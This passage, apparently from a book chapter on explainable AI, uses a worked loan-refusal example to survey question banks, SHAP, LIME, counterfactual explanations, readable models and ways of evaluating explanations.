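Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, adapted this work to machine learning. They began with published surveys of explanation methods and grouped the methods by what a user would see, such as a ranking of inputs or a similar past case. They then matched each group to the types of question it could answer. The methods could also answer two questions missing from Lim and Dey's types: what would have to change to get a different result, and what could change without affecting it. After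 adding training data, output and performance, they had nine categories, which Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, define in plain terms. Applied to the loan, they look like this:

| Category | The applicant's question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the system decide? | The formula and the cut-off of 20 |
| Why | Why did I get this result? | Compared with a typical applicant, 10 points lost on income, 8 on the late payment and 5 on debt |
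| Why not | Why was I not approved, as I was last year? | The late payment since then |
| How to be that | What would have got me approved? | An income of €3,800, a debt of €400 or no late payment |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | Income, as long as it stays below €3,800 |
| What if | What if I paid off half the debt? | A score of 17, so still a refusal |
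| Performance | How often is the system wrong? | Requires repayment records |
| Data | Which past loans is it based on? | Requires records of the training |
| Output | What can I do with this result? | Requires the lender's policy |

Even with a model this simple, someone who has the formula and the applicant's details can answer only the first six questions. A lender that publishes its formula has not explained how well the formula works, where it came from or what happens after a refusal.

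Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM about the categories. The practitioners first listed the questions that users asked about their products, then went through cards showing the question bank. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, 22 were specific to one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. The remaining 24 led to new entries about how the system changes over time, why it uses a particular feature, what a term means, and how it has treated other people.

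Questions about individual decisions came up for every product and often ranked at the top, typically because a result had surprised someone. The practitioners could usually answer "why" with the available methods, but struggled with "why not". Several who worked on text systems said that highlighting the words behind a prediction did not explain an error. Another had used LIME, a popular attribution method, on forecasts of clothing sales. It could attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut, but could not show whether a skinny cut would have done better. Liao and colleagues point out that the model often has no record of the outcome the user expected, and suggest letting users name it.

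The practitioners gave performance a low priority, which surprised the researchers. Many hesitated to show accuracy figures because lay users find them hard to interpret and a system may do worse on live data than in tests. Users needed to know whether the system was good enough for a particular purpose and what kinds of mistake it made.

Only three of the questions concerned counterfactuals, even though the CJEU singled them out as an answer that might be sufficient for a credit profile. One reason may be that few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations, so users did not know they could ask for them. Another probable reason is that the products studied mostly supported analysts, doctors and other professionals, who have less reason than a refused borrower to ask how to get a different result.

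Liao and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. All the practitioners worked for one company, and they were reporting users' questions rather than their own. The question bank nevertheless became a standard reference. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, describes it as representative of recent work on users' needs. But *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found few reports of its use in practice, and tried it with people using an AI system. The bank did not cover several needs that came up repeatedly, and the researchers added 11 questions. It is best used as a prompt for interviews with the people who will receive the explanation, because nobody has shown that it is complete.

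### Specifying each question

One response to such a long list of questions is to answer as many as possible. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, propose scoring a text by how well it answers a set of basic questions (why, how, what if, who, when and so on) about each aspect of the thing explained. They accept that a text can be explanatory in this sense and still be false. A letter that covers everything also hides the one answer a refused applicant needs among dozens of others.

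It is better to choose and specify the questions before building the explanation. Each specification should state who is asking, what they will do with the answer, what foil they have in mind, and what would show that the answer is wrong.

A job title does not identify the asker precisely enough. Liao and Varshney list the usual groups (developers, business owners, decision-makers, affected people and regulators) but note that one person's needs vary. A doctor new to a risk-assessment system wants an overview of it, and later wants to know how it assessed the patient they are seeing.

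How much detail an explanation needs depends on its intended use. One of the IBM practitioners worked on a system that predicts late deliveries. If the cause is the weather, the supply chain manager can do nothing, but a smaller problem may need only a quick phone call. An explanation that ranked the inputs correctly would still be useless for that job if the manager couldn't use it to tell these cases apart.

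For the loan, the specification might contain these entries:

| Who asks | What they will do with the answer | Foil | What would show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who suspects an error | Ask the lender to correct the file | The same application with correct data | The letter omits an entry that lowered the score |
| Applicant who wants to try again | Pay off debt or wait for a pay rise | An approved application of their own | They make the stated change, nothing else changes, and the lender refuses again |
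| Loan officer | Confirm or overrule the refusal | The decision the officer expected | Altering the input named as decisive leaves the result the same |
| Regulator | Look for unequal treatment | Applicants from another group with the same finances | Two applicants with identical inputs get different scores |

The last column gives people something they can check instead of a vague promise of clarity. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a person who is told that their income determined the refusal of their loan. If their income then rises, they can reasonably expect the system to approve the loan.

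The letter needs to state the conditions of its promise, though. If the applicant's income reaches €3,800 but they pay late a second time, the score is 38 − 10 − 16 = 12, and the new refusal does not make the old letter wrong. A new version of the model would also break the promise, so the letter should say how long its figures remain valid.

A lender can answer some questions only if it anticipates them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that nobody can tell which inputs stand in for age if the data doesn't include age. A lender that expects questions about age discrimination therefore has to collect applicants' ages, and the group recommends using them only to check the system.

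### Whether the rule is justified

An applicant can receive correct answers to all these questions and still have good grounds for complaint. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish between inscrutable and nonintuitive models. An inscrutable model has rules too numerous and complex for anyone to follow. People can follow the rules of a nonintuitive model but cannot make sense of the statistical relationship behind them. For instance, one employer's data showed that staff who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in the job. Anyone can understand a hiring rule based on that pattern, but it is much harder to tell why the pattern exists or whether an employer should act on it.

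Selbst and Barocas discuss the three questions of Doshi-Velez and colleagues together with later work on counterfactual explanations. They value explanations that help people get a better result, but object that this approach takes the decision rule as given and leaves the question "Why are these the rules?" unanswered. In their view, people learn how to do better under the existing rules, and responsibility for bad outcomes moves from the system's designers to the people it affects.

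In the loan model, the applicant knows that the late payment lowered their score by 8 points and that they would have got the loan without it. They still don't know why one late payment should count as much as €1,600 of debt, or why the lender requires 20 points when the applicant would have passed with a cut-off of 12.

People tend to fill this gap with intuition. Doctors already knew how asthma and pneumonia are related, so they could reject the rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. An expert could not have explained that rule and would have had no good basis for keeping or rejecting it.

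Intuition can also be too easily satisfied. Researchers used LIME on a model that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that it was relying on snow in the background. This seems obvious, since wolves are more likely to be photographed in snow, but the explanation would have sounded just as convincing with the animals reversed. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up.

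The objection holds against anyone who treats a description of a rule as a defence of it. It also affects much of the field, since Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI is meant to help people judge whether a decision is justified. But the three questions are still worth asking. Selbst and Barocas themselves think a model must first be understandable, because nobody can evaluate a rule they cannot follow.

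Description is also enough when people already agree on the standard, for example that someone else's late payment shouldn't count against an applicant. Likewise, Doshi-Velez and colleagues think no further explanation is legally necessary if changing only an applicant's race changes the outcome. They add that an unchanged outcome is less conclusive, because a system can infer race or gender from other data, such as shopping habits.

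Where nobody has settled the standard, Selbst and Barocas want developers to document the goals and constraints behind a model, how these shaped it, and how its output feeds into the final decision. A lender may want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach borrowers whom other banks overlook. Each aim can lead to a different model, and a reader cannot tell from the formula which one the lender chose.

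The specification should therefore include "Why is this the rule?" as a separate question, which the lender must answer from its own records and deliberations. According to the IBM interviews, users already ask a version of this question, such as why a system uses a particular feature. Part of the answer can be checked against repayment data. The 8-point penalty would have no support if borrowers with one late payment had repaid as reliably as others with similar income and debt. The lender must still decide whether to excuse a payment that went late during a hospital stay. A written record of its reasons would not prove the decision right, but it would give the applicant or a court something specific to dispute.

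## Choosing a kind of explanation for each question

Once the questions are written down, the lender needs a method that can answer each one. The common methods all produce a short list of inputs, figures or cases, so people easily mistake one kind of answer for another.

| Kind of explanation | What the applicant can learn from it | What people often read into it |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-value attribution | How the inputs divide the gap between this score and a comparison score | What would happen if an input changed |
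| Local surrogate | How the model responds to changes close to this case | How the model treats applicants in general |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have led to approval | Which factor mattered most, or every factor the model uses |
| Example | Which past cases resemble this one and how they turned out | Why the model decided as it did |

### Shapley values and the comparison case

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a prediction among its inputs and called the result SHAP. The calculation starts from a comparison case and replaces its values with the applicant's, one at a time, recording how far the score moves at each step. Because the order can matter, the method averages over every possible order. For input i out of n inputs,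 the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs already replaced, v(S) is the score after those replacements, and the sum is over every S that excludes i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In the loan model the order makes no difference, so an input's share is its weight times the difference in its value between the two cases. In a comparison with the typical applicant, who earns €4,000, income's share is 10 × (3 − 4) = −10.

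Averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender deducted a further 6 points from anyone who owes at least €2,000 and has also paid late. The applicant's score would fall to 6. Replacing the typical applicant's debt with this applicant's would lower the score by 5 points without the late payment and by 11 with it, so debt's share would be the average, −8. But if this applicant cut the debt to the typical €1,000, the score would rise by 11, because the late payment would still be on file.

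Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares add up to the whole gap, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values for dividing a given gap, but it doesn't settle which gap to divide. SHAP normally starts from the average prediction over a dataset, and a lender can also choose a single case:

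| Comparison case | Its score | Income | Debt | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income €4,000, debt €1,000, no late payments | 35 | −10 | −5 | −8 |
| Income €3,000, no debt, no late payments | 30 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

Changing only the comparison case moves the top reason from income to debt. Income still matters to the decision when its value in the table is zero, since another €800 a month would have reversed the refusal. The second row is the right one for an applicant who wonders why a debt-free colleague on the same salary got a loan, but a lender could also choose that comparison to keep income out of the letter. The specification should therefore name the comparison case, and the letter should state it.

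### Local surrogates

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. It chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how poorly g approximates the real model f near case x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. In Ribeiro and colleagues' version, L is the sum of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z, where πₓ(z) shrinks as a copy gets further from x. Ω rules out any surrogate with more than a set number of inputs.

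The method can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism and was right on 94% of held-out messages. The surrogate showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. Accuracy on similar messages could not have revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

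A surrogate is only meant to hold near the case, and the user decides how near. Suppose a lender fits one to the decision to approve or refuse a loan, using copies of the case in which income and debt vary by up to €500 and the late payment stays the same. The best copy scores 19.5, so the model refuses them all and the surrogate gives both inputs a weight of zero. Those weights are accurate within this range but don't help the applicant. If the copies vary by up to €1,000, some are approved and the weights are no longer zero. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is highly irregular even close to the case, there may be no faithful surrogate this simple. They suggest telling the user how well the surrogate matched the copies.

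Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's surrogate gives exactly the Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, if it is fitted with one particular weighting of the copies. LIME usually uses a rule-of-thumb weighting instead, so its shares may not add up to the gap.

### Counterfactuals and the choice among them

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the altered case x′ that minimises

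λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target output is y′, which is 20 for the loan, and d is the distance between the real and the altered case. The search keeps increasing λ, the weight on hitting the target, until the altered case gets close enough to it. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely input k varies across the data, so a change counts for less in an input that varies a lot. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the resulting sentence short.

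One decision has many counterfactuals because different changes to the inputs can meet the same condition. The loan applicant needs 8 more points and can get them from income, debt, the late payment or a combination, such as €400 more income and €800 less debt. In a neural network, a search can also reach different answers from different random starting points. Wachter and colleagues propose using these answers as a set of alternatives.

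The distance determines which counterfactual counts as smallest. Suppose the MAD of income is €1,000:

| Change that reaches 20 points | Distance if the MAD of debt is €1,000 | Distance if the MAD of debt is €4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €800 more | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Owe €1,600 less | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Whether this applicant is told about income or debt depends on how widely other applicants' debts vary. The table omits the late payment because the formula doesn't work when the MAD is zero, as it is for late payments. This lender's applicants lose an average of 2 points for late payments, which is a quarter of a late payment each, so at least three in four have none. The lender therefore has to set the distance for late payments by hand.

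Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They searched for changes that would give an average prediction for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the result included a grade average of 8.4, far outside the expected range. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

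Some of the answers were impossible to act on. For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual included being white. The students couldn't follow that as advice, but they could use it in a complaint, because it shows that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that the model ignores race, since it describes only one way to reach the target. The loan applicant could also use an answer to challenge a decision. They can't undo a late payment, but they can dispute one that belongs to somebody else.

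Even a change that looks feasible may not work as described. Wachter and colleagues' search treats the inputs as independent, but a higher income may come with a new job, and a model that counts length of employment would respond to both changes. They accepted this for checking data and to avoid the difficult task of building a causal model, but advice about the future needs more care. They suggest, for instance, calculating a change of income together with a change of career.

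Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the smallest change differs from person to person because of circumstances the database doesn't record. One applicant has savings and can clear €1,600 of debt tomorrow, while another expects a pay rise. A lender that sends a single counterfactual chooses which part of their finances the applicant will try to change, usually without knowing which is easier. Sending several reduces this problem, but the lender still decides what to leave out, so the specification should include the distance measure and a list of inputs that the applicant cannot change.

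### Explanation by example

Past cases can serve as an explanation. In the nearest-neighbour method they also make the prediction:

ŷ(x) = (1/k) × Σ yᵢ, summed over the k past cases closest to x

For a loan, yᵢ is 1 if borrower i repaid and 0 if not. If seven of the ten closest borrowers repaid, the prediction is 0.7, and those ten cases fully explain it. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares this to medicine and law, where practitioners check decisions against earlier cases. Rudin describes neural networks that do something similar with pictures. The network learns typical parts, such as the head of a blue jay, and classifies a new bird by a weighted sum of its similarities to them. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from.

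With other models, somebody selects the examples after the decision, and the examples can't show why the model decided as it did. The loan formula doesn't use past borrowers' cases. Similarity also needs a definition, just as distance does for counterfactuals. Our applicant has a similar score to the person described earlier who earns €5,000, owes €6,000 and is also refused. But the applicant's finances are closer to those of someone who differs only in earning €3,800, and who gets the loan. A lender could present either person as a similar case, and the applicant would draw opposite conclusions about whether the refusal was consistent.

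### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost none minded if the raw figures differed, since the methods use different scales. They did mind if the methods named different top inputs, ranked them differently or disagreed about whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing in another.

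Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

|top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

The two Shapley comparisons for the loan have a feature agreement of one half for the top two inputs, because both include the late payment but only one includes income. For the top input alone, agreement is zero. Both explanations are correct, so disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong, as they may answer different questions.

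The researchers compared six methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP and four that use gradients, meaning the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly. The defendants' data came from COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it overstates how well the methods agree here because the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs, so any two lists had to share at least three.

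Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered, while some gradient methods' rankings of individual pixels had almost nothing in common. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from whether the methods rank regions or pixels.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants who saw SHAP's chose it two-thirds of the time. Participants commonly said they chose an explanation because of the theory behind the method or how recent it was, because it matched their intuition, or because they usually used LIME and SHAP for data in tables. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition means choosing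 the one that sounds plausible, which would have favoured the "critical credit history" falsehoods in the refusal letters described earlier.

Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used some measure such as faithfulness. The paper's often-repeated figure of 86% who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

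*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that adjusts how much they disagree. But methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so agreement cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

### What attributions cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a common use of attributions has no general justification. People use them to infer how the model would respond if an input changed. A loan with a more complicated income rule shows why this can fail:

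| Monthly income | Points under a steady rule | Points under an uneven rule |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 | 30 | 30 |
| €3,500 | 35 | 25 |
| €4,000 | 40 | 40 |

An income of €3,000, compared with the typical €4,000, has an attribution of −10 under both rules, so nobody can tell from the attribution which rule the lender uses. But a pay rise of €500 would add 5 points under the steady rule and subtract 5 under the uneven one.

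The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would have on its own. SHAP is both complete and linear, as is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the comparison case to the real one.

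Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and then judges whether the model has some behaviour near the case, such as rising with income. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of rejecting it when the model doesn't. If the judgment has to hold up for every model the user might face, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss reaches 1 as well, so the attribution adds nothing to guessing.

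The proof assumes that the input varies continuously around the case, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the argument extends to inputs with more than a few separate values. It also assumes that at least some comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. Finally, the possible models must include ones that behave one way near the case and differently elsewhere, as the uneven income rule does. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

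Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments that partly answer a fair objection, that guarantees for every possible model are a very high standard and real training might rarely produce the models on which explanation methods fail. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether the methods could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output responded to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on data in tables, but not on images. The experiments didn't include tree models like those in Pratama and Tseng's credit system, so it is less certain how far the results apply to lending.

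Despite the theorem, the user can still recover the weights of a linear model. If €1,000 less income has a share of −10, the model gives 10 points per €1,000 of income. This doesn't work when both cases have the same income, as in the comparison with the debt-free applicant. The gradient is also reliable for extremely small changes.

The user can test larger changes by running the model on them. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to a 5% change in ten inputs. The check catches more than 90% of the models that do, with no false alarms. This is not much work for a lender with its own model, since in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 altered copies of an input. The lender should therefore answer an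 applicant who asks what would happen after a pay rise by running the model with the higher income, rather than by giving an attribution.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions the lender should use a model that people can read, which would avoid most of these problems. An explanation completely faithful to a black box would be equivalent to it, so the black box would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, without that person knowing it.

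An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe the model. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, and that ProPublica should not have assumed that the two models used the same inputs.

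Complexity also causes errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, most files contain a mistake. Rudin's alternative has three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences, and it predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS in one Florida county.

Much of the argument depends on Rudin's claim that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes when the inputs are meaningful, as in lending. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and reports that it performed as well as the black boxes. Rudin argues that this is to be expected because limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the best accuracy, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable one.

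Supporters of post-hoc methods have several replies. Wachter and colleagues point out that applicants don't need to understand the model to act on a counterfactual or use it to contest a decision. Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies find it harder to profit from them. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy, but also found that readable models were not inherently more explainable.

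Readable models also require someone to choose a question. Anyone can read the loan formula, but the lender still has to choose a comparison case and a counterfactual. Readability lets people check that choice. If the lender published its uneven income rule as a curve, the applicant could see the dip at €3,500 that the attribution hid.

### What readable models give up in accuracy

Reviewers still disagree about whether explainability reduces accuracy. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, holds that it generally does. Rudin had complained that a well-known chart of the trade-off between them, from the US defence research agency DARPA, was not based on any data. Measurements are now available, and the result depends heavily on the dataset and on which readable model is used.

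The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, is among the strongest candidates. Like the loan formula, it adds up a separate contribution from each input, but it learns the shape of each contribution from the data, so the effect of income can be a curve instead of a straight line (*FlagGAM*, 2026). *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models for data in tables. The EBM ranked behind carefully tuned boosted trees, a common type of black box, and well ahead of linear models. Comparing a black box with a linear formula therefore overstates how much predictive performance is lost by choosing a readable model.

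TabArena's main ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of comparisons. The ratings don't show how much a model wins by. A model with an error of 10.1% loses every time to one with 10.0%, though few borrowers would notice the difference. The benchmark therefore also reports improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's. In this example, it is about 1%.

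Black-box models have become stronger since Rudin wrote. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model pretrained on artificial tables so that it can predict from new data without retraining. At the end of October 2026 it ranked eleventh of 99 entries on TabArena, with a rating of 1,676. A random forest with default settings, a standard black box in 2018, has a fixed rating of 1,000. Rudin's finding that readable models matched the black boxes of the time may no longer hold on every dataset where it once did.

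*XNNTab* (2025) reports scores for seven datasets on a 0-to-1 measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree, two traditional readable models, scored 0.015 below the boosted trees on two datasets and 0.19 below on another. The paper's own method, a neural network designed to be readable, came within about 0.02 of the boosted trees on six datasets and fell 0.064 short on the seventh. Developers tend to present their own method favourably, so the results for the traditional models are safer to rely on.

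A lender has to try several readable models because it can't tell in advance which will do best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas were best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help predict which would be. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with the simplest model and measuring what each increase in complexity adds.

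Rudin proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, which would lead to disputes about whether anyone had searched hard enough for one. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. The milder rule suits the evidence better, because the accuracy gap between black boxes and readable models ranges from negligible to large. A lender would have to show how many more defaults its black box avoids than a readable model would, and a regulator could weigh that number against what applicants lose when nobody can read the lender's model.

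## Choosing between tests with experts, with lay people and without people

Whichever model and method a lender chooses, it will make claims about its explanations, such as that they are clear or help staff catch mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim described three levels of tests that could support such claims, based on who takes part and how closely the task resembles the real one.

### The three levels

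In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real job with the explanation. For example, doctors make diagnoses, or pupils use a system's homework hints and then sit a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people have written. For the loan, these could be letters by an experienced loan officer. These tests give the strongest evidence because they measure the result the system is supposed to produce. They also cost the most, since experts are scarce and expensive and a badly designed experiment wastes their time. Giving the experts a shorter or partial task reduces the cost.

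Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that keeps the essential parts of the real one, so lay people can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output or say what would change that output. Researchers can recruit many more people for less money, and vary one feature while holding everything else constant. This suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure.

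Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A computer calculates a formal proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the number of inputs it mentions, and can do so for thousands of cases overnight. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most suitable after tests with people have validated the type of model or the proxy. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

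Some researchers prefer to test explanations without people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists their objections to using participants. Crowd workers are often poorly paid, other teams can rarely replicate the results, and participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, even when another explanation describes the model better. The last objection is serious if participants only choose the explanation they prefer, because their choice then shows only which one they find plausible. It is weaker when researchers check participants' answers against the model's actual output.

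### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule is that the type of test should match the claim. They compare a mismatch to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy. A lender might make any of these claims about its loan explanations:

| Claim | Suitable test | What the result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation helps loan officers find refusals they should overturn | Loan officers review real applications with and without it | Whether it helps applicants |
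| People can work out how to get approved more easily from a counterfactual than from a list of points | Lay people read one or the other about an invented applicant and choose a change | Whether real applicants would act on it |
| A new search method finds counterfactuals that change fewer inputs | A computer runs the old and new methods on 10,000 refusals and counts the changes | Whether anyone finds the new ones easier to use |

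For the first claim, Doshi-Velez and Kim would also accept an experiment with a closely related task, such as reviewing shortened files. They would not accept a count of inputs as evidence that the explanations help loan officers, though a developer may be tempted to offer one because it takes only an afternoon to obtain.

### When a formal measure counts

Doshi-Velez and Kim want studies of real tasks to show which features a simplified task has to keep, and tests on simplified tasks to show which formal measures track what people can do. A paper that presents a sparser explanation as an improvement therefore assumes that earlier work has shown people do better with sparser explanations.

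This assumption can fail. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, cite studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. Results from simplified tasks also may not hold for real ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn against relying on stand-in tasks or on participants' own ratings.

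A measure also loses its value as evidence if the explanation method was designed to optimise it. Dembinsky and colleagues give counterfactuals as an example. A search that minimises the distance between the real and the altered application will score well on distance, but this shows only that the search works.

Requiring validation with people makes sense for measures of how understandable an explanation is, but much less for measures of faithfulness, which does not depend on the reader. If a lender's letter promises approval at an income of €3,800, the lender can check the promise by running the model, and surveying readers would not make the check more valid. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar of researchers in the field, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend checking that an explanation is technically correct before showing it to participants.

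Running the model separates a false explanation from a misunderstood one, so it is a better first step than asking people to predict the model's output. People may predict wrongly because they misread a true explanation, or correctly by luck when the only outputs are "approved" and "refused". Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue nearly the opposite in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*. They say that tests without people can effectively measure only stability, meaning whether similar cases get similar explanations, and that asking people to predict the output measures faithfulness directly, because nobody could do it accurately with a false explanation.

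### A matrix of tasks and methods

To find out which explanations suit which jobs, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table. Each row would be a real task, each column an explanation method, and each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. One cell, for example, might show how well a decision tree fewer than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. A computer could then look for a few hidden qualities that account for the whole table:

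score(task i, method j) ≈ Σₖ tᵢₖ × mⱼₖ

Here tᵢₖ is how much task i benefits from quality k, and mⱼₖ is how much of that quality method j provides. Shops use the same technique to recommend products from other customers' ratings. With invented scores out of ten, part of the table for the loan might look like this:

| Task | Counterfactual | Every input's share | Three largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
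| Applicant plans another application | 7.6 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Compliance officer looks for forbidden inputs | 2.7 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Loan officer reviews a refusal | 5.5 | 6.0 | not tested |

Two qualities, which one could call brevity and detail, reproduce these numbers. The counterfactual provides 9 units of brevity and 2 of detail, the full list provides 3 and 9, and the list of three provides 7 of each. If the loan officers give each quality a weight of 0.5, the counterfactual scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5 and the full list scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6, which matches their results. The list of three should therefore score 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 7, which makes it the most promising method to test next. Almost any interpretation would fit a table this small, so a real study would need many more tasks. The computer would also return the qualities without names, so researchers would have to guess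 what they mean and then check.

Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed in advance that tasks may resemble each other in whether they concern one case or general patterns, what the problem's formal statement leaves out, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. Preventing a medical error at the bedside and removing abusive posts from social media, for example, both require a quick decision about a single case, despite their different subjects. A scientist studying a large genetic dataset, by contrast, may have days to work.

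Their guesses about methods concern cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation. A chunk can be a raw input such as debt, a derived concept such as "neurological disorder", or a whole example. Methods may differ in the form and number of their chunks, in whether they build new chunks from simpler ones, in how they express uncertainty, and in how the chunks interact. Expertise affects what counts as one chunk. A loan officer may read "overstretched" as a single idea, while an applicant has to learn that it means a debt of at least €2,000 and a late payment.

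### How far anyone has tested the idea

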